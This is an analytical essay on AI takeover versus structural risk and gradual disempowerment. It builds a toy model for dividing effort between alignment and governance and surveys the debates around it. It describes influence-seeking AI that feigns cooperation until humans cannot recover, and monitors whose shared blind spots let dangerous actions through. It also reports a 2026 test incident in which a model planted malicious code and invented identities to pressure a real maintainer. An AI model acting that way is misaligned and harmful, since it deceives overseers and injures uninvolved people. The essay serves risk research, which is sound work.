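# Dividing effort between AI takeover and structural risk when each affects the other

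## The two risks and how they combine

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave people without control over their own future in two main ways. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize control from humans by acting against their wishes. For example, a largely automated army might ignore its generals' order to stand down. *Structural risk* comes from incentives, competition and dependence, and it can arise without any single system or person intending harm. Suppose a bank pays staff to check each loan decision its software makes. A rival that skips the checks is faster and cheaper, so the first bank drops them too. Ten years later, no bank employs anyone who could make the decisions instead.

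A takeover presupposes *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the fear that a sufficiently intelligent misaligned system would be more powerful than humanity and able to dominate it. Structural risk does not require misalignment, since the bank's software may do exactly what the bank asked. Obedient AI could also produce *power concentration*, in which a small group of people, rather than machines, gains lasting control over everyone else.

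People living in these end states might find them hard to tell apart, since in each, most people hold rights and titles that no longer have any effect. How the world got there matters because it determines what would have helped.

### Where the distinction came from

In the late 2010s, analysts mostly divided the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes. Their main example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had at first blamed, detected the victim early enough to brake. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make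 the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

Technology can also reshape the incentives around it. Before 1914, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn a set of defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a rough test for such causes, which is to ask whether changing one person's behaviour would reduce the risk. If the risk would barely change, the remedy has to change many people's behaviour together. Regulation and legal liability can do this within a country, but no authority stands above countries,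 so they have to build the norms and institutions themselves.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a failure with a slow part and a fast part. The slow part arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error is a good way to reduce *reported* crime, but preventing crime takes an understanding of what works and why. Machine learning widens the gap between the two, so companies, police forces and legislatures get better and better at hitting proxies for what people want, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The fast part concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training could favour them, because performing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. The example of the disobedient army comes from this part. Christiano attributes both parts to a failure of "intent alignment", or getting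 AI systems to try to do what their users want. Even the slow decline therefore has a technical cause in this account, though later writers connected the two less closely.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, and governments are too absorbed in their own crises to respond jointly. Kasirzadeh argues that the two kinds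 of risk need different governance. Central controls on advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, would address decisive risk, while a network of sector regulators would pool their data to address accumulative risk, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *gradual disempowerment*, the structural scenario that now dominates discussion, people lose influence little by little as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Unlike an accumulative catastrophe, it need not end in breakdown, and in some versions the economy booms throughout. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* and built the case for it in six steps.

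1. Markets, governments and other large social systems serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Labour's share of US economic output has stayed near 60% for over a century, and even a dictatorship needs human police, who may refuse an order.
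3. If AI does the work instead, both of these weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or to listen to them.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI can chase the reward more effectively. Online content that holds attention at the user's expense is a familiar case.
5. The systems act on one another, so trouble spreads. Companies that gain from replacing workers can use those gains to lobby governments and to shape public opinion in favour of more replacement.
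6. If several systems drift at once, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. At the extreme, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they may struggle to feed themselves.

The argument depends heavily on the claim in step 2 that institutions serve people because institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this dependence is hard to see, since nobody has observed institutions that don't need people. Their closest evidence is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and so can be less responsive to its citizens. The comparison is suggestive but partial, because such a state still needs human soldiers and officials.

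Step 5 answers the objection that one system could rescue people from another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them, and they have lost any leverage they had as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The argument doesn't require an AI system to disobey anyone, so they conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough. Critics of this conclusion include *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which disputes the mechanisms of gradual scenarios.

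The proposed remedies fall into four groups. One group measures AI's influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still follow it. Another limits that influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in key sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. They sacrifice value, so companies have a motive to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind one that does not.

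A further group of measures would strengthen human control through faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that AI output in fields such as law and science be understandable to people, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. The last group, which the paper calls system-wide alignment, is research into how a whole society of people and machines could keep serving human interests. It is the least developed of the four, and according to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

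### How each risk feeds the other

A *hybrid model* is an account of AI risk in which structural change makes takeover more likely or easier, or misaligned AI speeds up structural change. *What failure looks like* already described both effects.

Dependence makes a takeover easier. *Delegation* means giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle, and it becomes *irreversible delegation* when people cannot take the task back in time or without unacceptable losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation in that position may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch the system off, but find them of little use because it has no workable alternative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a loop that makes this worse, in which people who rely on AI lose abilities and so rely on it more. Dependence may also change how a misaligned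 system behaves. Christiano imagines a point at which society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Such a failure would most likely come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. An influence-seeking system does best by cooperating until society reaches that point, after which it has more to gain from the collapse.

Misaligned AI benefits from dependence and has reason to encourage it. In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems begin by making themselves useful. They earn money for their owners and give officials sensible advice, so officials consult them more often. From the outside, this looks like a good product selling well. Tests for good behaviour may not help much, because they also reward systems that are good at appearing well behaved, and once AI outthinks its human inspectors, the inspection must also be delegated to AI. Fixing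 small failures promptly could even do some harm, by preventing a medium-sized shock that might have made society rely less on AI. It is unclear how much of this to expect, because that depends on how often training produces influence-seekers, and Christiano wrote that he did not know. Ordinary commercial incentives push towards dependence anyway, so a misaligned system might need to do little more than go along with them.

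### Three kinds of effort

*Technical alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue their intended goals. *Oversight preservation* means keeping people able to check, correct and stop AI systems. It includes maintaining *human fallback capacity*, which is the skills, staff and equipment needed to keep a service running without AI. *Structural governance* covers the laws, agreements and institutions that shape incentives, competition and the distribution of power around AI.

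As a first approximation, technical alignment addresses takeover, structural governance addresses structural risk, and preserving oversight addresses both. For example, a hospital that can run for a month on paper records can disconnect a system that misbehaves, and can also reverse a delegation it regrets. But the Uber case shows that this division is too simple, because competitive pressure led people to turn off a technical safeguard that was already in place. A *cross-effect* is the effect, good or bad, that work on one risk has on the other.

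### Footing in 2026

Neither risk is purely hypothetical any longer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven of them a hard cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 of 122 runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The conditions were unusual because the testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards,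 and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no legitimate solution.

One explanation was that the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes to indicate that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. As more were added, Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample. When the notes also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked where their own answers acknowledged the harm. This is misalignment, but the agent was trying to finish its task rather than gain power. A person who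 read the code stopped the original attack.

No single incident demonstrates structural risk. AISI (2026) observed in October that people increasingly use models to carry out long tasks without human supervision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot use, drew the link to gradual disempowerment by arguing that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, while their output departs from human values, then economically and culturally important work will depart from those values too. The July test also had a structural element. Evaluators commonly allowed open internet access, having judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and AISI admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

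Money, skilled people and political attention for this work are limited, so funders and governments have to decide how to divide them between technical alignment, oversight preservation and structural governance. Takeover and structural risk can each increase the other, so effort against one changes the value of effort against the other, and sometimes reduces it. Funders and governments therefore can't just estimate the size of each risk and how far extra effort would reduce it, as they could if the two were independent.

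## How interaction changes the value of each kind of work

A small model illustrates how the value of work on takeover depends on what happens to structural risk, and vice versa. Nobody has measured any of its numbers, which were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### A worked example

Suppose society either becomes deeply dependent on AI or does not. Deep dependence means that most essential institutions would struggle to work without AI.

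- **m** is the chance that AI systems attempt a takeover, here 20%.
- **s** is the chance of deep dependence, here 50%.
- **v** is the chance that an attempt succeeds. It is 60% under deep dependence (v₁) and 20% otherwise (v₀).
- **d** is the chance of lasting disempowerment if no takeover succeeds. It is 20% under deep dependence (d₁) and 2% otherwise (d₀).

Total risk = s[mv₁ + (1−mv₁)d₁] + (1−s)[mv₀ + (1−mv₀)d₀]

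Each square bracket adds the chance of a successful takeover to the chance that people escape one but lose their influence anyway. Out of 1,000 possible futures, suppose society is deeply dependent in 500. Takeovers succeed in 60 of those, and 88 of the remaining 440 end in gradual disempowerment. In the 500 futures without deep dependence, takeovers succeed in 20 and about 10 more end in disempowerment. That makes roughly 178 bad outcomes, a total risk of 17.8%.

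Suppose technical alignment halves m. Total risk falls by 3.4 percentage points, to 14.4%. If structural governance halves s instead, total risk falls by 5.9 points, to 11.8%. Doing both lowers total risk by 8.6 points, to 9.2%. This reduction is smaller than the sum of the two separate reductions, 9.3 points.

The shortfall arises because the two projects partly prevent the same disasters. Some takeovers succeed only because society is dependent. Either project can prevent such a takeover, so when both would, the second adds nothing. With the values of v and d above, the formula simplifies to 0.02 + 0.18s + 0.196m + 0.284ms. The last term multiplies m by s, so reducing one lowers the gain from reducing the other. Halving m is worth 3.4 points when s is 50%, but only 2.7 points once governance has brought s down to 25%.

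### What the ranking depends on

In this example, halving dependence does more good than halving takeover attempts. This would be disputed by a sceptic about gradual disempowerment, who might accept that dependence makes a takeover easier but doubt that it would make people lose their influence without one, and so set d₁ at 2%, the same as d₀. A pessimist might think deep dependence nearly always ends in disempowerment and set d₁ at 90%.

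| Value of d₁ | Total risk | After halving m | After halving s | After halving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (sceptic) | 9.8% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| 20% (base example) | 17.8% | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| 90% (pessimist) | 48.6% | 47.3% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

For the sceptic, work on takeover comes first instead. With everything else fixed, the two halvings are equally valuable when d₁ is just under 10%. Two people could therefore fund opposite kinds of work even if they agree about how likely AI is to attempt a takeover, how likely society is to become dependent, and how much dependence helps an attacker.

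The two kinds of work can also reinforce each other. In the pessimist's row, halving both m and s gains slightly more than the sum of the gains from halving each alone. The pessimist expects people in a dependent society to lose their influence whether or not AI attempts a takeover, so preventing attempts helps mainly in futures that avoid dependence. Governance makes those futures more likely, which makes alignment more valuable. With these numbers, the two kinds of work switch from competing to reinforcing each other when d₁ reaches about 67%.

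The better choice depends on cost as much as on d₁. In the base example, halving s removes 1.75 times as much risk as halving m, so it is the better choice only if it costs less than 1.75 times as much. For the sceptic, halving m removes twice as much risk as halving s, but halving s is still better if it costs less than half as much. Neither cost is known even roughly. Halving the chance of deep dependence might take an international agreement, while halving the chance of a takeover attempt might take a scientific advance that money can't reliably buy.

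The sceptic's lower total is not progress, because nobody has made the world safer. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, draws this distinction for climate change. He says that cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas evidence that temperatures respond less strongly to emissions than people had feared showed that the risk had been lower all along.

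Learning the value of d₁ would still be useful, because it could change which project a funder chooses. Suppose a funder can afford only one halving, each option costs the same, and the funder gives even odds to the base example and the sceptic's version. Without further research, the best choice is to halve s, which gains 3.9 points on average. If research settled the question first, the funder could choose the better project in either case and gain 4.9 points on average. The research would therefore add about one point, roughly a quarter of the gain from halving s without it.

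### When dependence and takeover attempts go together

The calculations so far treat m and s as independent, which is probably wrong. Christiano's influence-seeking systems, for example, cooperate until society can no longer recover from their failure. If AI systems behaved like that, takeover attempts would be more common under deep dependence. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 30% under deep dependence and 10% otherwise, which keeps the average at 20%. Total risk then rises to 19.2%. Halving both chances of an attempt lowers it to 15.1%, and halving s lowers it to 11.6%. Work on dependence is more valuable than it was under independence because it now also makes takeover attempts less likely.

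The same 30% and 10% could also arise if a race between developers led them to neglect alignment and to push AI into every institution. In that case, slowing adoption would not make a carelessly built system less likely to attempt a takeover, and halving s would reduce total risk to 12.6% rather than 11.6%. Easing the race might reduce risk more, since it would lower both m and s. A funder therefore needs to know both how often dependence and takeover attempts occur together and why.

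Attempts could also be rarer in dependent societies, because people may delegate most to systems that have earned their trust. If success in alignment led people to delegate more, a rise in s from 50% to about 66% would cancel the entire gain from halving m.

Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to have some positive correlation. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes on the book, describes a check for when the strength of the correlation is unknown. The analyst assumes that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and looks at how the answer changes.

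In the base example, total risk is 20.6% if takeover attempts happen only under deep dependence and 14.9% if they happen only without it. Halving s remains the better choice throughout. The sceptic's preference disappears if attempts happen only under deep dependence, because halving either m or s then reduces the sceptic's total risk from 13.8% to 7.9%. Someone who gives no weight to gradual disempowerment could then have as much reason to work on dependence as on alignment.

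### Dependence as a risk factor

An *existential risk factor*, in Ord's sense, is a condition or event that is unlikely to destroy humanity's long-term potential by itself but makes some other catastrophe more likely to do so. His main example is war between great powers. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that around a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain to stay at peace. By these estimates, great-power war accounts for more than one percentage point of risk, more than most of the specific dangers in the book.

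The same test works on the model. Removing deep dependence altogether lowers total risk from 17.8% to 5.9%, a fall of 11.8 points when calculated before rounding. About 9 of those points would exist even if AI never attempted a takeover, and the rest arise because dependence helps an attacker. So in the base example, dependence is both a risk factor and a danger in its own right. For the sceptic it is only a risk factor, and removing it lowers total risk by 3.9 points.

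Removing takeover attempts from the base example lowers the risk by 6.8 points, and removing dependence lowers it by 11.8. These reductions add up to 18.6 points, more than the whole risk, because some disasters have both causes and are counted twice. Ord proposes dividing resources among risks in proportion to their contributions to the total when the risks are equally easy to reduce, or when nobody knows which is easier. This rule is harder to apply when risks interact, because the shares depend on how one assigns the overlap.

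*A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers after seven weeks of work on the same chapter, raises other problems with the rule. The four traced it to an article by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which states it as a conjecture without a proof. They also object that the risks in the book are plainly not equally easy to reduce. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, for example, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, but it is unclear how the problem of unaligned AI would even unfold. This objection matters for dividing effort between takeover and dependence, because assuming equal difficulty would ignore any difference in how hard the two are to reduce.

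Ord's figure for great-power war is a single overall judgement. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the forum writer poppinfresh (2022) instead estimated the probability of each step in each pathway, and arrived at a 1% to 2% chance of existential disaster from such a war before 2100. The two results are close, but this is weak support for either, because poppinfresh expects some of the inputs to change by a factor of ten with further research. The model also leaves out the effects of international tension short of war. Tension could make countries cooperate less and build dangerous weapons faster, but it could also lead them to develop better defences, and poppinfresh was too unsure of the balance to quantify it. This omitted pathway is the one most like structural risk, so adding up only the pathways that analysts can quantify may undervalue structural work.

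### Prevention, response and resilience

A different way to divide effort starts from the stages of a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from growing to a global scale, and *resilience* lets enough people survive and recover afterwards. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is

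p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

Halving any one of the three factors halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which factor they can halve the most times for their money, rather than which they can cut by the most percentage points. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is almost certain to be global whatever anyone does, so the money should go into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies for after an impact. Returns also diminish as the cheapest ways to reduce each factor run out, so a large budget should normally cover all three.

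The takeover part of the model has this form, because a takeover needs both an attempt (m) and a success (v). Halving v₁ and v₀ together reduces total risk from 17.8% to 14.4%, as does halving m. If the two take equal effort, better ways of detecting and stopping a misaligned system are therefore as good as making misalignment rarer. The sceptic's tie arises for the same reason. If attempts happen only under deep dependence, a takeover needs dependence, an attempt and a success, so halving the probability of any one of them has the same effect.

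Gradual disempowerment does not fit into this product, because it is a separate way to lose rather than a further barrier that a takeover has to cross. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) explain in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* that humanity has to survive every separate risk, so the chances of survival multiply. Suppose humanity faces one catastrophe with a 4% chance of survival and another with a 40% chance. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

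When the risks are separate, reducing one *raises* the value of reducing the other, because preventing a takeover achieves more if people would otherwise keep control of their future. In the model, this applies to v₁ and d₁, and human fallback capacity, such as the hospital's paper records, could lower both. Halving v₁ alone cuts total risk by 2.4 points and halving d₁ alone cuts it by 4.4, but halving both cuts it by 7.1, to 10.7%. Halving s instead leaves it at 11.8%, so on these numbers, making dependence safer does more good than making it less common, if both take the same effort.

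Elga and colleagues also work out how to divide a budget among independent risks when the chance of surviving each one rises in proportion to spending on it. For each risk, the funder divides the current chance of survival by the improvement that a given sum would buy. The funder spends first on the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio equals the next lowest, then spends on both. The rule favours risks that are cheap to reduce and risks that humanity is least likely to survive.

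Few people find this intuitive. In experiments with a total of 2,072 participants, Elga and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They responded sensibly to how much the money would help in each case, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the worst odds, even when the instructions emphasised the chances of survival. People who divide effort between AI risks by instinct may well make the same mistakes, which is a reason to calculate the split even from poor estimates.

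Neither scheme settles how to divide effort when risks affect each other. The rule from Elga and colleagues works only if the risks are independent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover how to divide money between different risks or how layers interact. Their example of an interaction is travel restrictions in a pandemic, which slow the disease but might also slow research on a treatment. They also say that slow structural changes, such as growing specialisation and global interdependence, can weaken several layers at once. They leave open whether work on these underlying conditions does more good than work on particular threats.

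### Judging a project by its effect on total risk

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, proposes a way of accounting that keeps both kinds of risk in view. A failure-mode analysis asks how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. The paper divides existential risk from AI into two branches:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

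Permanent loss covers extinction, a collapse that civilisation cannot recover from, and the permanent disempowerment of survivors. Gradual disempowerment can fall in the last term of the sum, and an analyst can drop that term only by assuming its probability is zero. The paper concludes that anyone comparing interventions should consider the whole sum, because a measure that prevents some catastrophes also changes which ones remain.

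The base example shows how both the number of attempts and the rate at which people defeat them can mislead. Out of 100 futures, 20 contain a takeover attempt and 8 of the attempts succeed. Suppose a new monitoring system stops 10 attempts, but 9 of them were clumsy and would have failed anyway. Now 10 futures contain an attempt and 7 contain a takeover, so the number of takeovers has fallen by an eighth. A regulator who counts attempts would report that the danger has halved, while one who tracks how often people defeat an attempt would report that things have got worse, because that rate has fallen from 60% to 30%.

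The paper also warns against treating safeguards as independent. Suppose two automated checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both checks use the same underlying model and share its blind spots, the figure could be close to 10%. Such correlated failures would make v higher than multiplying the miss rates suggests. They become more likely as institutions come to rely on the same few AI systems, which is another way a structural change would weaken a technical defence.

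### Limits of the model

The ranking depends most on d₁, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate. Disempowerment counts only if it lasts, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. So even a society that had already lost control could not observe d₁ directly. The paper gives no calibrated probabilities for any of its terms.

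Published estimates don't fill the gap, partly because what they cover is often unclear. *The Precipice* mentions a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future" alongside the danger of AI seizing control. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that a reader can't tell whether Ord's figure for unaligned AI includes this slow slide. Anyone who used that figure for takeover and added a separate estimate for disempowerment might count the same futures twice.

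The formula is also applied only once, whereas dependence and misalignment would affect each other over years. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps how each could develop, without trying to quantify them. Chin notes that people often call a risk structural when it arises mainly through feedback loops and cascading failures. In such a system, a small reduction in dependence this year could prevent a much larger increase later, or could disappear as competitors catch up. A single fixed value of s doesn't account for either possibility, and it omits the value of keeping options open.

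The four critics of *The Precipice* doubt that forecasts of unprecedented events deserve much weight. They write that there is no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead, and they could not agree on whether a poor estimate is better than none. They propose investing first in resilience against any disaster, up to some acceptable level, and only then targeting particular risks. This approach has some appeal for AI, because fallback capacity helps in most versions of the model. But people would still need to compare risks, because they would have to decide what level is acceptable and because a well-stocked shelter does not help against gradual disempowerment.

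Finally, the model treats all bad outcomes as equally bad and leaves out power concentration. A government could halve s by taking control of all advanced AI and limiting its use. The formula would show a gain of 5.9 points even if the policy gave a few officials lasting power over everyone else.

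## The dispute over which risk deserves more effort

In the worked example, the choice between work on takeover and work on dependence depended mainly on d₁, the chance that a deeply dependent society loses its influence for good even without a successful takeover. Much of the argument about priorities since early 2025 concerns this number, although participants rarely put it that way. Some think it is low and see gradual disempowerment as a side effect of other dangers, while others think society could solve technical alignment and still lose its influence. Most of them argued in blog posts and comments, so many of the positions are first thoughts, as the writers often said.

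### Whether gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI

The fullest sceptical case is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson, who also studies how small groups could use AI to stage coups, thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge, which makes them cases of power concentration. He guesses that every human losing power despite successful technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

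His economic argument is that if AI does all the work, human wages disappear, but people still own the companies, land and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to those owners. If they do earn wages, companies can build more computers and run more copies until competition pushes an AI worker's pay down to the cost of running it, leaving it nothing to save. Governments could tax any surplus beyond that. Most people might end up with very little, but humans as a group would still decide what the economy produces. They would also keep their influence over culture, because AI systems that make news, films and companions would need to please people with money to spend.

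The political part concerns how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power. If alignment has succeeded, each can consult a truthful AI adviser that predicts the danger. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson could not find a concrete trade-off that would make them give up control rather than reach an agreement.

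Kulveit replied that this sets an unusually high bar for alignment. Kulveit thinks disempowerment can happen even if AI is aligned in a weaker sense, meaning that it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without serious failures. Disempowerment could not happen if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, but the weaker sense is closer to the usual aim of technical alignment. Davidson answered that even if AI were aligned only in the weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

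Another co-author found it easy to imagine leaders losing control. A leader might accept a bargain that brings a century of wealth and influence but lets AI systems take over afterwards. Once some leaders accept, the others have to match their short-term gains or fall behind. Even if everyone would gain from cooperating, they would have to agree on how to split the gains, and no split is obviously right.

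The ten-to-one guess covers only futures in which *everyone* loses power, so its effect on priorities depends on which futures d₁ counts. If d₁ counts only those, Davidson's view implies that it is small. If d₁ also counts futures in which a few owners and officials hold everything, his view allows it to be much larger, because he accepts that AI pushes strongly towards concentrated wealth and gives states less reason to serve their citizens. His argument may therefore change the goals of structural work more than the amount of funding it should get.

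Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the scenario he doubts. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that do not seek power but are not fully loyal. These systems do some of what their owners want and spend the rest of their effort on things nobody values. Companies that let them act freely outcompete the rest. People adopt beliefs that justify this, for example that AI systems deserve the resources or that the distant future does not matter. Customers prefer assistants that reassure them, so developers stop selling ones that give warnings. Governments cannot reach a deal because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its training data and code. By the end, more than 99% of economic output goes to the AI systems' own purposes.

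Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because he thinks people would use AI researchers to fix such partial misalignment. The same co-author doubts that a fix would be enough. If safe systems perform worse than unsafe ones, competition could stop companies from using the safe ones even after someone has worked out how to build them. The technical failure would then have a structural cause, as with the disabled brake in the Uber crash.

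### Legal ownership and real control

Davidson's economic argument assumes that people who own things can use them. Kulveit pointed out that property rights last only while a state enforces them, though they feel permanent in countries such as the United States and Britain. People without wages would depend on the state to protect their investments or to tax AI and share out the proceeds. Davidson asked why this would be a heavier burden than the state carries now. A defender of the paper answered that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but without wages everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if the pension is lost.

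The same defender noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant objected that such rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly, so the rules would shift wealth towards people who are allowed to invest. If so, the example supports Davidson, because it describes power concentration.

Kulveit next argued that people can hold formal power but little real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the 13th century. The king then had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority's name still refers to the king, but he no longer controls the revenue. Similarly, AI systems might collect income and draft laws in the name of people who have little influence over either.

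A commenter replied that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. After seeing revolutions in America and France, later British kings gave up most of their remaining power. If AI followed this pattern, it would seize some countries by force and others would then surrender, which is closer to a takeover. The commenter did see a parallel in culture, since some French aristocrats who read Voltaire came to agree with critics of their privileges. Neither comparison proves much about AI, because the power that kings lost went to other people.

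The hardest disagreement concerns institutions. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an organisation rather than its officials. He thinks officials often already serve their institution more than they direct it. If the AI serves the institution, officials may approve decisions they neither made nor understand. If it serves the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship, which the rest of the state and the public would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not notice and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's official purposes, such as protecting its citizens.

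The answer depends partly on legal and technical design. Someone must have the authority to change the goals of a government's AI and be able to do so without relying on that AI for advice. A government could settle both points before it delegates anything important, so structural governance has a fairly specific task here.

### Whether competition removes people from control

A thought experiment from a related online exchange isolates the role of competition. Two groups compete, each made up of people and AI systems, and only the more powerful group survives. The people in group A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The people in group B give the same instruction but add that humans must stay in charge. The person who proposed the example expects group A to win and its people to lose control.

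A sceptic replied that keeping people in charge might put B at almost no disadvantage. If alignment has succeeded, B's AI can compete exactly as A's does and still let people decide how to use what it gains. Keeping those people alive takes a tiny share of a rich economy. B would then have close to an even chance against A.

The sceptic also worked through the case where alignment remains unsolved. Suppose each group is equally likely to start ahead, and the lead is equally likely to be any length up to three months. B pauses for a month to work on alignment, so it stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work has an even chance of success, B's people keep control in one case in six, compared with one in two if they had not needed to pause.

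Pausing therefore cuts B's chances to a third, but in this version B pauses only once. The sceptic expects this, because an AI that is aligned well enough can help to align its successors. Defenders of the gradual scenario expect safety work to set careful groups back repeatedly, because each new system needs checking and careless groups can skip the checks. If they are right, even small setbacks could eventually push careful groups out of the competition. Measuring how much safety work sets careful groups back with each new system is therefore important and would help both sides.

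### Three conditions that might protect people

In the discussion beneath the original paper, a critic named three conditions that would make complete disempowerment unlikely.

- **Baseline alignment.** Developers who want to can stop AI systems from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements.
- **No strong AI rights.** Society does not let AI systems own property on the same terms as people until it is confident that they share human values.
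- **No hot global war.** Countries avoid a conflict so severe that risking humanity's destruction looks worthwhile to one of them.

The critic was most worried about the first condition. They estimated a chance of about 20% that AI systems able to replace people would scheme against their developers, and about 10% that serious lying would persist for other reasons despite some effort to prevent it. But they argued that losing any of the three conditions would be disastrous in many scenarios besides gradual disempowerment, so it might be better to work directly on the conditions than on anything more "systemic". If all three hold, the critic expected shareholders to keep receiving the profits of AI-run companies, much as they now do from companies whose managers they never meet.

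One of the paper's co-authors agreed with much of this but thought serious disempowerment could happen without any condition failing completely. Companies already do a lot of harm without lying outright, by pursuing profit ruthlessly or presenting true facts in misleading ways. The co-author expected the second condition to weaken first. AI systems might never gain legal rights, but competition would still lead people to hand them decisions, and oversight would be difficult. A chief executive who sees that a harmful practice keeps the company competitive can close a department, but that does not stop rivals from using the same practice.

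The co-author also gave a reason for concern that does not depend on d₁. They think gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does, but in a more general way. Gradual disempowerment would then be part of a hybrid model, and sceptics would also have a reason to work on it, as in the worked example. The co-author admitted that the paper does not develop this connection much, and neither side offered evidence of how strong it is.

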